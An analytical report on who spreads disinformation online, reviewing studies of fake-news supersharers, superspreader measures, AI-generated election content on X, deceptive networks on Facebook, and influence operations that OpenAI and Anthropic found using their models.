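In this example with invented numbers, a producer publishes 1,000 items, and each gets 50 baseline views. Five are picked up and gain 200,000 more views each. The total is 1.05 million views, 95% of which come from those five items. AI then lets the producer publish ten times as many items.

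| | Items | Items picked up | Baseline views | Views from pick-ups | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.05 million |
| Pick-ups rise in proportion | 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 10,000,000 | 10.5 million |
| Pick-ups stay at five | 10,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 million |

Someone who thinks AI changes who spreads content would expect a figure close to 10.5 million. On this view, each item is another chance to be picked up. If an item has a 1 in 200 chance, 1,000 items yield five pick-ups on average and 10,000 yield 50. Fake accounts that make an item look popular could also improve the odds.

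Simon and Altay would expect something closer to 1.5 million. The items' chances of being picked up aren't independent if they all compete for the same few presenters, politicians and places in the feed, or if a platform recognises near-copies and stops recommending them. The total could easily fall between the two estimates. With 15 pick-ups, for example, it would be 3.5 million.

Even if pick-ups stay at five, baseline views will eventually exceed the views from pick-ups if each item's baseline holds steady. At 20,000 items, baseline views total a million, as many as the pick-ups provide. At a million items, they total 50 million, though some of those might come from the operator's own accounts looking at each other's posts. The claim that amplifiers limit reach therefore also depends on baseline views per item falling as output grows.

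## How few accounts do most of the sharing

If a shortage of amplifiers limits the reach of disinformation, a few accounts should still do most of the sharing, but sharing should be less concentrated than before if AI lets one operator run a thousand accounts. To detect a change, researchers need to know how concentrated sharing was before generative AI and which group of people it was measured in.

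### Sixteen voters in 2016

The best-known figure comes from Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*. They matched Twitter accounts to public voter registration records to build a panel of 16,442 voters who were active on the platform between 1 August and 6 December 2016. This let them study ordinary Americans and leave out most bots.

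The study counted only political tweets that linked to a page outside Twitter. A link counted as fake news if it led to one of the 300 websites in the data that looked like news outlets but lacked their editorial standards. The fake news count therefore included true stories from those sites and left out false claims typed directly into tweets.

Sixteen people, 0.1% of the panel, made 79.8% of the fake news shares. The median member of this group, the supersharers, tweeted 71 times a day, while the median panel member tweeted about once every ten days. Fake news was still a minority of what supersharers passed on. The median supersharer shared 7.6 political links a day, of which 1.7 led to fake news sites.

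A percentage that depends on 16 people could have changed noticeably if a few of their accounts had been closed. The general pattern is better supported. Grinberg and colleagues compared fake news with several other kinds of content on Twitter and found that fake news was shared in an unusually concentrated way.

### Facebook in the same election

*Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) counted how many articles from known fake news websites individual Americans had posted on Facebook. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,500 people during the 2016 campaign and later asked them to share their Facebook profiles. The researchers could link 1,191 profiles to survey answers.

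| Fake news articles shared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–10 | 11–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,090 | 63 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Only 101 people (8.5%) had shared any fake news articles, and 63 of those had shared exactly one. Age was the most consistent predictor of sharing. People over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake news articles as the youngest group, after the researchers controlled for ideology, education and the total number of links each person shared.

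Guess and colleagues don't report how many people made 80% of the shares, but their counts allow an estimate. The 88 people who shared between one and four articles posted 131 in total. The 13 heaviest sharers, one of whom shared 50, must have posted between 128 and 290. Between 28 and 50 people, or 2.4% to 4.2% of the sample, therefore made 80% of the shares. That is at least 20 times the corresponding proportion on Twitter in the same election.

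Some of this gap may come from the sample. If one person in a thousand does most of the sharing, a sample of 1,191 will contain about one such person, and could easily contain none. Half of the Facebook users in the survey also refused to share their profiles, and heavy sharers of fake news may have been among them. But the platforms may differ too. The Facebook users who posted the most links were, if anything, less likely to share fake news, while the supersharers of fake news on Twitter were also among the heaviest sharers of political links in general.

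### The supersharers of 2020

Studying supersharers properly requires a panel large enough to contain many of them. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) used a panel of 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. It again identified fake news by its source and counted only political links.

In this panel, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, made 80% of the fake news shares, while 11,199 people, or 1.7%, made 80% of the shares of other political news. A small group did most of the sharing in both cases because most people rarely post about politics, but the group was about one-fifth the size for fake news.

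The average supersharer was 58 years old, 17 years older than the average panel member. Women made up 59% of supersharers and 50% of the panel, a difference that came entirely from Republicans. Registered Republicans made up 64% of supersharers, and Florida, Arizona and Texas had a larger share of supersharers than of the panel. The data don't show why these people shared so much, or whether they believed it.

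Baribi-Bartov and colleagues looked for automation among supersharers in three ways. They combined a bot-detection tool with manual checks and estimated that at most 7.1% of supersharers were bots. They found that supersharers posted at much the same times of day as everyone else. They also found no sign that supersharers made more use of apps that support automated posting.

Supersharers did stand out for retweeting, which made up 75% of the average supersharer's tweets, compared with 33% for the average panel member. The researchers conclude that most supersharers were people who pressed the retweet button over and over, although they can't rule out more sophisticated automation.

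Other studies found more automation among heavy sharers. Grinberg and colleagues thought it likely that many of their supersharers were "cyborgs", accounts that a person runs with some help from software. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, labelled 33% of the most active sharers of low-credibility articles as bots, compared with 6% of all accounts sharing them. Their sample was drawn from accounts that posted the articles, whoever ran them. A voter panel is unlikely to include bots with no voter behind them, so the 7.1% applies to voters and is a poor guide to how many bots were on Twitter.

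If most supersharers mainly retweet, a generative model's ability to write an article in seconds doesn't help them much, because retweeting takes even less time. AI could give them more material to share, but it wouldn't make retweeting any easier. This supports the view that the old patterns will hold, at least for false content that spreads through retweets.

### From sharing to exposure

A person can share hundreds of false stories that nobody reads, so Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked who followed the supersharers. Of the 641,144 panel members with complete network data, 5.2% directly followed at least one supersharer. By comparison, an estimated 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed an account controlled by the Russian influence campaign in 2016.

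Supersharers' followers were disproportionately people who already had a lot of fake news in their feeds. Among the tenth of the panel with the most fake news available from the accounts they followed, 22.1% followed a supersharer. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to the average follower, and were the only source of it for 11.3% of followers.

These figures count only direct followers. They include followers who never opened the app and leave out anyone who saw a supersharer's post because a friend shared it, so the true reach could be larger or smaller than 5.2%.

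In the 2016 study, 1% of the panel accounted for 80% of all exposures, a figure that Budak and colleagues later cited. Exposure was less concentrated than sharing, since 0.1% of the panel did 80% of the sharing.

The people who shared the most fake news and the people who were most exposed to it overlapped only in part. The 16 supersharers followed so many accounts that they also received 32% of the panel's exposures to fake news. Another 142 people, whose feeds contained a great deal of political content, received 36%, and the median person among them shared no fake news. Researchers who looked only at sharing to find the most exposed people would miss most of this second group.

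Exposure also reached far beyond these heavy users, since 61% of the panel had at least one exposure to a fake news link.

Grinberg and colleagues estimated exposure by taking a random sample of the tweets posted by the accounts each person followed and treating all of those tweets as ones the person might have seen. By this method, the median person among those who received 80% of the fake news exposures had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, which is more than anyone reads. Someone who follows thousands of accounts but logs in once a week counts as heavily exposed, so the method may overstate how concentrated exposure was.

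People outside the heaviest groups had an average of 204 potential exposures to fake news in the last month of the campaign. If they saw 5% of the tweets in their feeds, they would have seen about ten fake news links each.

### Measuring influence with the h-index

Researchers can identify supersharers by counting each account's posts, but to find superspreaders they have to measure how other people respond to those posts. The simplest way is to add up all the reshares, but a single widely reshared post can then give an account a high total even if its other posts were rarely reshared.

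*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) applies the h-index, which academics use to rate each other, to Twitter accounts. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, but they don't have 21 papers with at least 21 each. An account's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that other users have retweeted at least $h$ of its posts linking to low-credibility sources at least $h$ times each.

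These invented accounts show how it works:

| Account | Reshares of its misinformation posts | Total reshares | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 12, 4, 3 and 1 | 70 | 3 |
| B | One post with 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| C | 200 posts with 2 each | 400 | 2 |
| D | 20 posts with 20 each | 400 | 20 |

Account A scores 3 because three of its posts have at least three reshares each. To score 4, it would need four posts with at least four reshares each, and its fourth post has only three. Account B scores 1 even though one of its posts was reshared very widely. Accounts C and D have the same total number of reshares, but D scores ten times higher because its posts are regularly reshared. A high score requires both many posts and many reshares. An account with an h-index of 100 has at least 100 posts with at least 100 reshares each, which is at least 10,000 reshares in total.

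DeVerna and colleagues tested whether the measure could predict which accounts would later spread low-credibility content. They collected about 2.4 million tweets from a 10% sample of public tweets, all posted between January and October 2020 and linking to any of 738 low-credibility sources. They ranked 47,012 accounts by their behaviour in January and February. They then removed the accounts from the March to October data, one at a time from the top of the ranking, and measured how many retweets of low-credibility posts disappeared with them.

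Researchers compared the h-index with three other ways to rank accounts: total retweets, number of followers, and likelihood of being a bot. Removing the top ten accounts by h-index eliminated 34.6% of the retweets over the next eight months, compared with 34.3% for the top ten by total retweets. Choosing the ten accounts with full knowledge of those eight months would have eliminated 38.1%. The top 1,000 accounts, about 0.25% of those active in the later period, accounted for 73% to 78% of the retweets, depending on whether accounts were ranked by h-index or total retweets.

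The other two rankings performed much worse. Removing the ten most followed accounts eliminated almost none of the retweets, presumably because the biggest accounts on Twitter seldom posted this kind of content. The bot ranking performed worst, and removing more than 2,000 accounts still left most of the retweets. Bots may well have retweeted misinformation, but they rarely wrote the posts that spread.

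The h-index had one advantage over total retweets, which is that a platform using it to suspend accounts would remove fewer harmless posts. For the median account picked out by h-index, 7% of links led to low-credibility sources, compared with 3% for accounts picked out by total retweets.

The two rankings together produced 250 superspreaders. Twitter had suspended 111 of them by the time the researchers checked. Over half of those still active were political accounts, and 49 of these 54 were conservative. Others belonged to low-credibility news outlets and the people who ran them. The list also included the official accounts of both main US parties and the broadcaster Sean Hannity.

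With this test, DeVerna and colleagues could measure only the influence of people who posted links themselves, because Twitter's records credit every retweet to the original poster. In the dam example, the woman with 80 followers would get all the credit for the retweets that the radio presenter's audience made. Someone who only retweets has an h-index of zero, however many people they reach. A study that uses the h-index alone may therefore miss many of the voters who did most of the fake news sharing in 2020.

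*Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano, 2025) measured each account's contribution in two collections of tweets about Covid-19 by adding the reshares it made to the reshares it received. Accounts whose original posts other people reshared still filled the highest ranks, while heavy resharing became more common further down the ranking.

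The h-index could also understate the influence of an operator with many accounts. If an operator has 100 accounts, each with a single post that 1,000 people reshare, every account scores 1. A single account with all 100 posts would score 100.

### AI-generated content on X in 2024

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, applied these methods to AI-generated posts. They used 24.7 million tweets posted by 3.1 million users from July to September 2024, all containing keywords about the US presidential election. They trained a model to recognise AI-generated text and used GPT-4o for images. About 1.4% of the texts and 12% of the images appeared to be AI-generated.

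The paper reports that roughly 3% of "text sharers" posted 80% of the AI-generated texts, and 10% of "image sharers" posted 80% of the AI-generated images. These figures resemble those from older studies of fake news, but the comparison depends on whether "text sharers" means the 170,980 people who posted at least one AI-generated text or all 3,108,782 people who posted any text.

The paper's totals show that 3% of the 170,980 people who posted AI-generated texts cannot have posted 80% of those texts. If 1.37% of 24.7 million tweets were AI-generated, there were about 339,000 AI-generated texts. Eighty per cent of those is about 271,000, which leaves about 68,000. If 3% of the group, or about 5,100 people, had posted the 271,000, the remaining 165,900 people would each need at least one AI-generated text to be in the group, but only 68,000 texts are left.

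The same reasoning gives a minimum for the number of people, $k$, who posted 80% of the texts. If $N$ people posted $A$ AI-generated texts between them, the other $N - k$ people posted 20% of the texts and at least one each. So $N - k$ can't be larger than $0.2A$, and

$$k \geq N - 0.2A \approx 171{,}000 - 68{,}000 = 103{,}000$$

That is 3.3% of everyone who posted text, which matches the reported figure of roughly 3%, and 60% of the people who posted any AI-generated text. Sharing was hardly concentrated within that group. On average, each person posted two AI-generated texts in three months.

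The result for images works the same way. About 275,000 AI-generated images came from 88,045 people, and 10% of those people can't have posted 80% of the images. Ten per cent of the 379,025 people who shared any image is about 38,000, which fits the totals and equals 43% of the people who shared an AI-generated image.

The fake news studies allow a rough version of the same comparison. In 2020, 2,107 panel members were supersharers and another 10,464 shared at least three fake news links, so supersharers were at most 17% of the people who shared any fake news. In 2016, about 3,800 panel members shared political links, and 6% of them, or roughly 230 people, shared fake news. The 16 supersharers were about 7% of those 230.

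| Content | Everyone in the sample | People who posted 80% | As a share of the sample | As a share of people who posted any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news links, Twitter, 2016 | 16,442 voters | 16 | 0.1% | About 7% |
| Fake news links, Facebook, 2016 | 1,191 survey respondents | 28 to 50 | 2.4% to 4.2% | 28% to 50% |
| Fake news links, Twitter, 2020 | 664,391 voters | 2,107 | 0.3% | At most 17% |
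| AI-generated texts, X, 2024 | 3,108,782 people who posted about the election | About 103,000 | 3.3% | 60% |
| AI-generated images, X, 2024 | 379,025 people who posted images about the election | About 38,000 | 10% | 43% |

On either measure, AI-generated content on X was less concentrated than fake news had been on Twitter. The share of the sample that posted 80% of the AI-generated texts was about ten times the share that posted 80% of the fake news links in 2020. Chen and colleagues also conclude that AI-generated content came from a broader base of users. But fake news on Facebook in 2016 may have been about as widely spread among users as AI-generated text was on X.

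### Why a panel and a keyword sample differ

The samples on Twitter and X are not directly comparable. Researchers build a voter panel by choosing people and then collecting their tweets, so the panel includes many people who never mention politics. They build a keyword sample by choosing tweets first, so everyone in the sample has posted about the subject at least once. Suppose 1,000 people have accounts, 200 of them post about an election, and ten of those post 80% of the false claims. Those ten make up 1% of a panel but 5% of a keyword sample, although their behaviour is the same.

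Silent users can't explain the whole gap, because it remains when the comparison covers only people who posted the content. A keyword sample may also contain companies, campaign accounts, foreigners and bots, which a voter panel mostly leaves out. The keyword sample can also miss posts that don't contain the keywords, so a person who shared 50 AI-generated images might appear to have shared only two.

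A more serious difference is what the researchers counted. The fake news studies counted links to untrustworthy publishers, while Chen and colleagues counted anything that looked AI-generated, whether true, false or a joke. A voter who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a sincere tweet therefore counts the same as a paid propagandist. The detector could also wrongly label a few posts from each of many users as AI-generated, which would make sharing look less concentrated than it was.

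The 2024 figure for AI-generated text also lacks a baseline. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could show that fake news sharing was unusually concentrated because they measured other political news in the same panel. To make the same comparison for AI-generated text, researchers would need to know what share of people posted 80% of all the election tweets in the 2024 collection. If that share were also about 3%, AI-generated text would be no more concentrated than election tweets in general.

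The second view predicts greater spread across accounts. But an average of two AI-generated texts per person looks more like occasional use by many ordinary people than like a busy network of fake accounts, though the average could hide a few such networks. Chen and colleagues analysed accounts individually and left coordination between them for future research, so their figures don't show how concentrated AI-generated disinformation was by account or by operator.

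### The accounts that spread AI-generated posts

Chen and colleagues also used the h-index to look for superspreaders of AI-generated content. They excluded users with fewer than five relevant posts or no retweets on any AI-generated post, then counted the top 1% of the rest as superspreaders, which gave 175 for text and 128 for images. Choosing the top 1% will always produce some superspreaders, so their existence isn't a finding. The researchers also didn't test how much of the spread would disappear without these accounts, a test DeVerna and colleagues had run for low-credibility links.

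The superspreaders differed from other people who shared AI-generated content in how often they paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers a blue tick and priority in replies and searches. Among the superspreaders of images, 82.8% paid for it. The rate was lowest, at 34.5%, among people who shared AI-generated text but weren't superspreaders. Paying may have helped the superspreaders find an audience, or people who already wanted an audience may have been more willing to pay.

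Among superspreaders of AI-generated images, 88 had a clear political affiliation, of whom 64 leaned right and 24 leaned left. Superspreaders of AI-generated text were almost evenly split, with 77 on the right and 74 on the left. DeVerna and colleagues had found a conservative majority among misinformation superspreaders, which matches the result for images but not for text.

Superspreaders also scored higher on Botometer, a tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely an account is to be automated. The scores of image superspreaders clustered around 0.2 and 0.6. A score above 0.5 suggests a bot, so this group may have included both ordinary users and partly automated accounts. Botometer relied on data that Twitter stopped providing in 2023, and the researchers could score only accounts created before May of that year. The result therefore excludes any fake accounts created later for the 2024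 election.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025), the published version of the study, covers only images and omits the findings on text. It keeps the main findings that about 12% of the images were AI-generated and that around 10% of users shared 80% of the AI-generated ones.

All of these studies concern platforms where people reshare each other's posts. On TikTok, an account can reach a large audience without anyone resharing its videos, so the accounts that matter may be the producers' own. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined TikTok and Instagram and found many accounts that specialised in AI-generated content. Such accounts had posted all of the most viewed AI-generated videos in its first TikTok sample. Much of their output was "AI slop", low-quality material mass-produced with AI, and some accounts used it to sell products or guides to making money from such material. The content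 was not necessarily false, but if producers of disinformation work in the same way, researchers who look for frequent resharers will miss the accounts that spread it.

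## Whether producers or amplifiers decide how far a post travels

An account can post a great deal without affecting how far any claim travels. To compare producers with amplifiers, researchers need to know which accounts the producer controls, and they usually learn this only after a platform or an AI company exposes an influence operation. The most detailed evidence comes from operations run before generative AI was common. Since 2024, AI companies have also described operations that used their models.

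### State-run trolls in 2016

*On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election* (Salamanos, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) studied 152.5 million tweets that 9.9 million users posted about the election between 21 September and 7 November 2016. Twitter later released a list of 8,275 accounts that it linked to state campaigns by Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and 822 of these trolls appeared in the data.

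The researchers collected every link to a web page, picture or video that at least one troll had shared, whoever had made the material. To estimate how each link spread, they assumed that Ana got a link from Ben if she shared it after he did and had previously replied to him or mentioned him. This method produced 88,714 cascades for links that more than 100 people shared. The table compares the trolls with authentic users who had direct contact with them, such as replying to a troll's tweet.

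| | Trolls | Authentic users in contact with trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that shared the links | 620 | 105,755 |
| Cascades they started | 647 | 54,111 |
| Cascades they started that passed 1,000 accounts | 12 | 725 |
| Accounts that influenced more than 1,000 people | 4 | 511 |

Salamanos and colleagues conclude that authentic users were the source of the viral cascades and that only four trolls were truly influential. The totals support this, but there were about 170 times as many authentic users as trolls. The average troll started about one cascade, roughly twice as many as the average authentic user in the table. Trolls' cascades were also slightly more likely to reach more than 1,000 accounts (1.9% compared with 1.3%). The trolls did rather well for their number, but there were too few of them to account for much of the spread. An operator with many AI-run accounts might have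 enough to do so.

The trolls were often amplifiers too, because they shared links that other people had made or already posted. When the researchers removed the trolls from the data, some cascades broke into smaller pieces, but the distribution of structural virality hardly changed.

These results all depend on inferred paths. The researchers didn't collect retweets, the simplest way to pass on a tweet, so they may have missed much of the trolls' influence.

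### Coordinated accounts as amplifiers

A producer can also use its own accounts to amplify posts by others. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, examined this tactic in the 2019 British general election. They classed accounts as coordinated if their retweeting histories were exceptionally similar, and found 1,192 such accounts among 205,277 retweeters. The method can't distinguish paid operators from keen party activists, so the 1,192 may include both.

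The researchers reconstructed the cascades of 49,331 tweets that coordinated accounts had retweeted. They left out any tweet that a coordinated account had written, so they tested these accounts only as amplifiers. On average, coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than other accounts (after 259 minutes compared with 354) and were fewer steps from the original poster (1.26 compared with 1.56). However, each one brought in only slightly more direct resharers on average (0.61 compared with 0.53).

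Coordinated accounts appeared mostly in small cascades. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that these accounts can help a post start spreading, but that its later spread depends on spontaneous sharing by other users.

They also report that as the coordinated share of a cascade grew, the share of links between coordinated and other accounts rose to about half and then levelled off. They conclude that adding coordinated accounts past this point gains nothing. But chance alone could produce a similar limit. If links form at random, the share that join coordinated accounts to others peaks at half, when half the accounts are coordinated. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence about how well coordination works.

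### Measured reach on Facebook and Instagram

Neither study could measure how many people saw the posts. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does so using Meta's data on the number of different people who viewed each network's content. It defines a deceptive network as a coordinated group that misleads people about who is behind it, whether or not its posts are false. The data cover 49 such networks that Meta had caught, of which 13 had strategic aims such as political influence and 36 used politics to make money.

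Between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021, the networks' posts and reshares of them reached 36.8 million adult Facebook users in the United States, or about 15% of those active in that period. On Instagram they reached 3 million, or about 2%. Three of the 49 networks accounted for more than 70% of everyone reached.

The researchers counted people who saw a post directly from a network's account separately from those who saw it because an unaffiliated account reshared it. The table shows the three largest networks on Facebook and a fourth that spread differently. Some people saw posts both ways, so the two middle columns add up to more than the total.

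| Network on Facebook | Reached directly (millions) | Reached through unaffiliated accounts (millions) | Total reach (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, a US marketing firm | 1.27 | 13.01 | 13.40 |
| A profit-seeking group in Kosovo | 3.64 | 7.65 | 10.46 |
| Another profit-seeking network (FMO34) | 0.47 | 9.40 | 9.65 |
| A profit-seeking network with few reshares (FMO29) | 2.26 | 0.19 | 2.41 |

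The firm Rally Forge used fake profiles of Americans to post on behalf of Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation. About 97% of the people it reached saw at least one of its posts through an account unconnected to the firm. This is the strongest evidence that amplifiers decide how far a post travels, because the figure includes people who saw posts as well as people who reacted to them.

About 5.7% of the people who saw the networks' content on Facebook, or roughly 2.1 million people, reshared some of it. Appel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks had targeted accounts with many followers. The large audiences may have come from a few celebrities, from many people with 200 friends each, or from both.

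Producers mattered too. Eight of the networks reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook, although anyone who saw their posts could have reshared them. Two of the largest acquired an audience, Rally Forge by spending about $1.15 million on Facebook ads (possibly over a longer period than the study covered) and the Kosovo group by taking over an existing comedy page. On Instagram, a network operating from Mexico and Venezuela reached 2.8 million people directly, about 95% of everyone the 49 networks reached there.

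### Why the amplified share can mislead

A high share of views from reshares doesn't show whether the producer or the amplifiers had more influence. Suppose 10,000 people see a post directly, 5% of them reshare it, and each reshare brings 200 new viewers. The 500 reshares add 100,000 viewers, so about 91% of the post's reach comes from amplifiers. But the reshares would have added only 10,000 viewers if the producer had started with 1,000, or if the post had been duller and only 0.5% of viewers had reshared it. The number of viewers that reshares add is the producer's first audience multiplied by the share who reshare, which depends on the post's appeal, and by the new viewers each amplifier brings.

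Researchers can separate these influences only by changing one and holding the others fixed. Appel and colleagues came closest, using data from an experiment in which some Facebook users had feeds without reshares. These users saw less of the deceptive networks' content, but they also used Facebook less overall. Too few participants had seen any of the content for the researchers to tell how much of the drop came from the missing reshares and how much from the reduced use.

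### When politicians and their supporters build a claim together

Producers and amplifiers are harder to tell apart when they respond to each other, as they did in the 2020 US election. Donald Trump told his followers for months to expect fraud, and his campaign asked them to look for evidence. On election day, voters in Chicago and Arizona complained online that the felt-tip pens at their polling stations were bleeding through the ballot paper. The ink did bleed through, but officials could still count the ballots.

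Many of the early complaints came from people with small followings and didn't travel far. Conservative activists then presented the complaints as proof that someone was cancelling votes for Trump. The claim spread rapidly on Twitter the next day, when political commentators and two of Trump's sons shared it.

The voters reported an observation, the activists turned it into an accusation, and the story Trump had already told made the accusation plausible. In cascade data, however, the source would be whoever wrote the most widely reshared tweet. Politicians who amplify claims can also influence what people produce, because supporters learn what kind of evidence a politician will share and can now make it with an image generator instead of looking for it.

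### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who expose an operation can rarely measure its reach as Appel and colleagues did, so many use the Breakout Scale instead. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, introduced it in *The Breakout Scale*, which Brookings published in 2020. He wanted to compare operations as soon as investigators found them, using evidence anyone could check. The examples below apply the scale's six categories to the fake clip about a cracked dam.

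| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Members of a local Facebook group pass the clip around |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The same people also share it on WhatsApp, or it spreads to anglers' and parents' groups on Facebook |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Anglers, parents and conspiracy theorists share it on Facebook, TikTok and X |
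| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media | A radio presenter repeats the claim on air |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for governor repeats it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council evacuates the town |

The scale records which kinds of boundary an operation has crossed, not how many people it reached. An operation that reached 13 million people in several communities on Facebook alone would be in Category Two if no news outlet or prominent person picked it up. One that reached 500 people across two communities and two platforms would be in Category Three.

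The ratings also aren't independent evidence that amplifiers matter, because Nimmo defined Categories Four and Five to require amplification by the media or prominent people.

### One batch of tweets with very different audiences

AI companies can sometimes find social media posts that match text their models wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes how users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, used ChatGPT to write batches of comments. OpenAI named the operation "Fish Food".

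One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed came from an account with over 600,000 followers and had more than 150,000 views. The least viewed came from an account with 827 followers and had 57 views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views.

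OpenAI infers that the accounts' follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. The comparison is useful because the same model wrote all six tweets in response to the same request. But six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed. To isolate the effect of AI, OpenAI would also have to compare them with human-written tweets from the same accounts.

It is also unclear whether the large account was an amplifier. None of the X accounts had a declared connection to Rybar, and OpenAI couldn't establish how the tweets had reached them. The account with 600,000 followers was an amplifier if its owner was independent, but if the operators controlled it, the producer already had an audience. In both cases the tweet's reach depended on the account's existing followers.

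Running many accounts doesn't guarantee an audience. The same OpenAI report describes a Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the user later asked it to edit a status report that showed the campaign had gone ahead. The user described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Yet none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI checked in late November 2025 had more than four views, and the most viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so moderation may partly explain the low view counts.

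### AI-assisted operations that broke out

OpenAI reported in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) that none of the five operations it described scored above Category Two. Two operations in its February 2026 report reached the low end of Category Four, both by getting articles into news outlets.

OpenAI called one of these operations "Trolling Stone". Its operators used ChatGPT to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and to attack the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of him. They set up Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets, but the pages typically had a few hundred followers and their posts got fewer than ten reactions. Most of the operation's comments were replies to its own articles. Even so, regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of the articles.

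The other, "No Bell", produced articles for African readers that praised Russia and criticised Western countries. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but news sites in several African countries published its articles.

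Fish Food got a lower rating, at the top of Category Three, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlets amplifying it. Yet Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. Fish Food may well have reached far more people than the other two operations, though the audiences for the placed articles are unknown.

*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes two more operations, both probably from China. One posted comments and comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The people behind the data-centre posts had studied Facebook's groups, advertising tools and recommendation system to work out how to build an audience. Their posts still drew little authentic engagement, and OpenAI found no meaningful breakout. OpenAI put the tariffs campaign in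 Category One.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The table uses Anthropic's account of who ran them.

| Operation | Where its content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support for Kenya's government | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
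| A French advertising agency selling political content | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | Two |
| A Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| An Iranian opposition movement in exile | Its own broadcast and social media outlets | Two |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Iranian messaging apps and international platforms | Three |
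| Fake news supporting Bangladesh's Awami League party | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| A campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | A radio station, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Outlets including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti | Not rated |

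The French agency's network shows that publishing a lot can achieve little without an audience. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them on X through its commenting accounts, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before the network could build an authentic audience, so it's uncertain whether the network would have gained one with more time.

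Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it daily. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017. The operation also got airtime on the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

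In the Russian state media cases, staff at established newsrooms used Claude to write and edit copy. One post that Anthropic matched had about 2,000 views on Telegram, while other text went out on air. Claude made the staff more productive, but the outlets already had their audiences before the staff used it.

Together, the two companies rated 12 operations in these three reports from 2026. Three operations reached Category Four, and none went higher. The operators of those three all placed material in news outlets. None of the 12 operations reached the mainstream media simply by posting a lot on social media.

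The companies' judgements aren't entirely consistent, however. Anthropic put the Iranian opposition movement in Category Two because its content stayed on the movement's own accounts and outlets, which included television, satellite and shortwave radio. The Central African operation also relied on a station within its own network, though local news outlets carried its material too. An analyst who gave those local outlets less weight could have rated the operation lower.

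### Operations and audiences that the companies miss

These cases are not a random sample of AI-assisted operations. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which may make operations look more successful than they usually are. Early detection has the opposite effect, because an operation that a company stops in its first weeks has little time to find an audience. The companies also have a commercial interest in showing that misuse of their models had little effect.

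Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can watch an operation that runs an open model on its own computers. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February report described doing this with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Anthropic says that even when operators use Claude, its visibility ends once the operation goes live. After that, Anthropic depends on public posts, other companies' data and outside reporting.

Public posts give an incomplete picture of reach. On Instagram in 2020, only 0.34% of the people who saw content from the deceptive networks reshared it, or about 10,000 out of 3 million. An outside researcher who counted resharers could have greatly underestimated the audience. Public view counts can also overstate reach. The operators of the Malaysian platform could set how many artificial views each account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's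 account.

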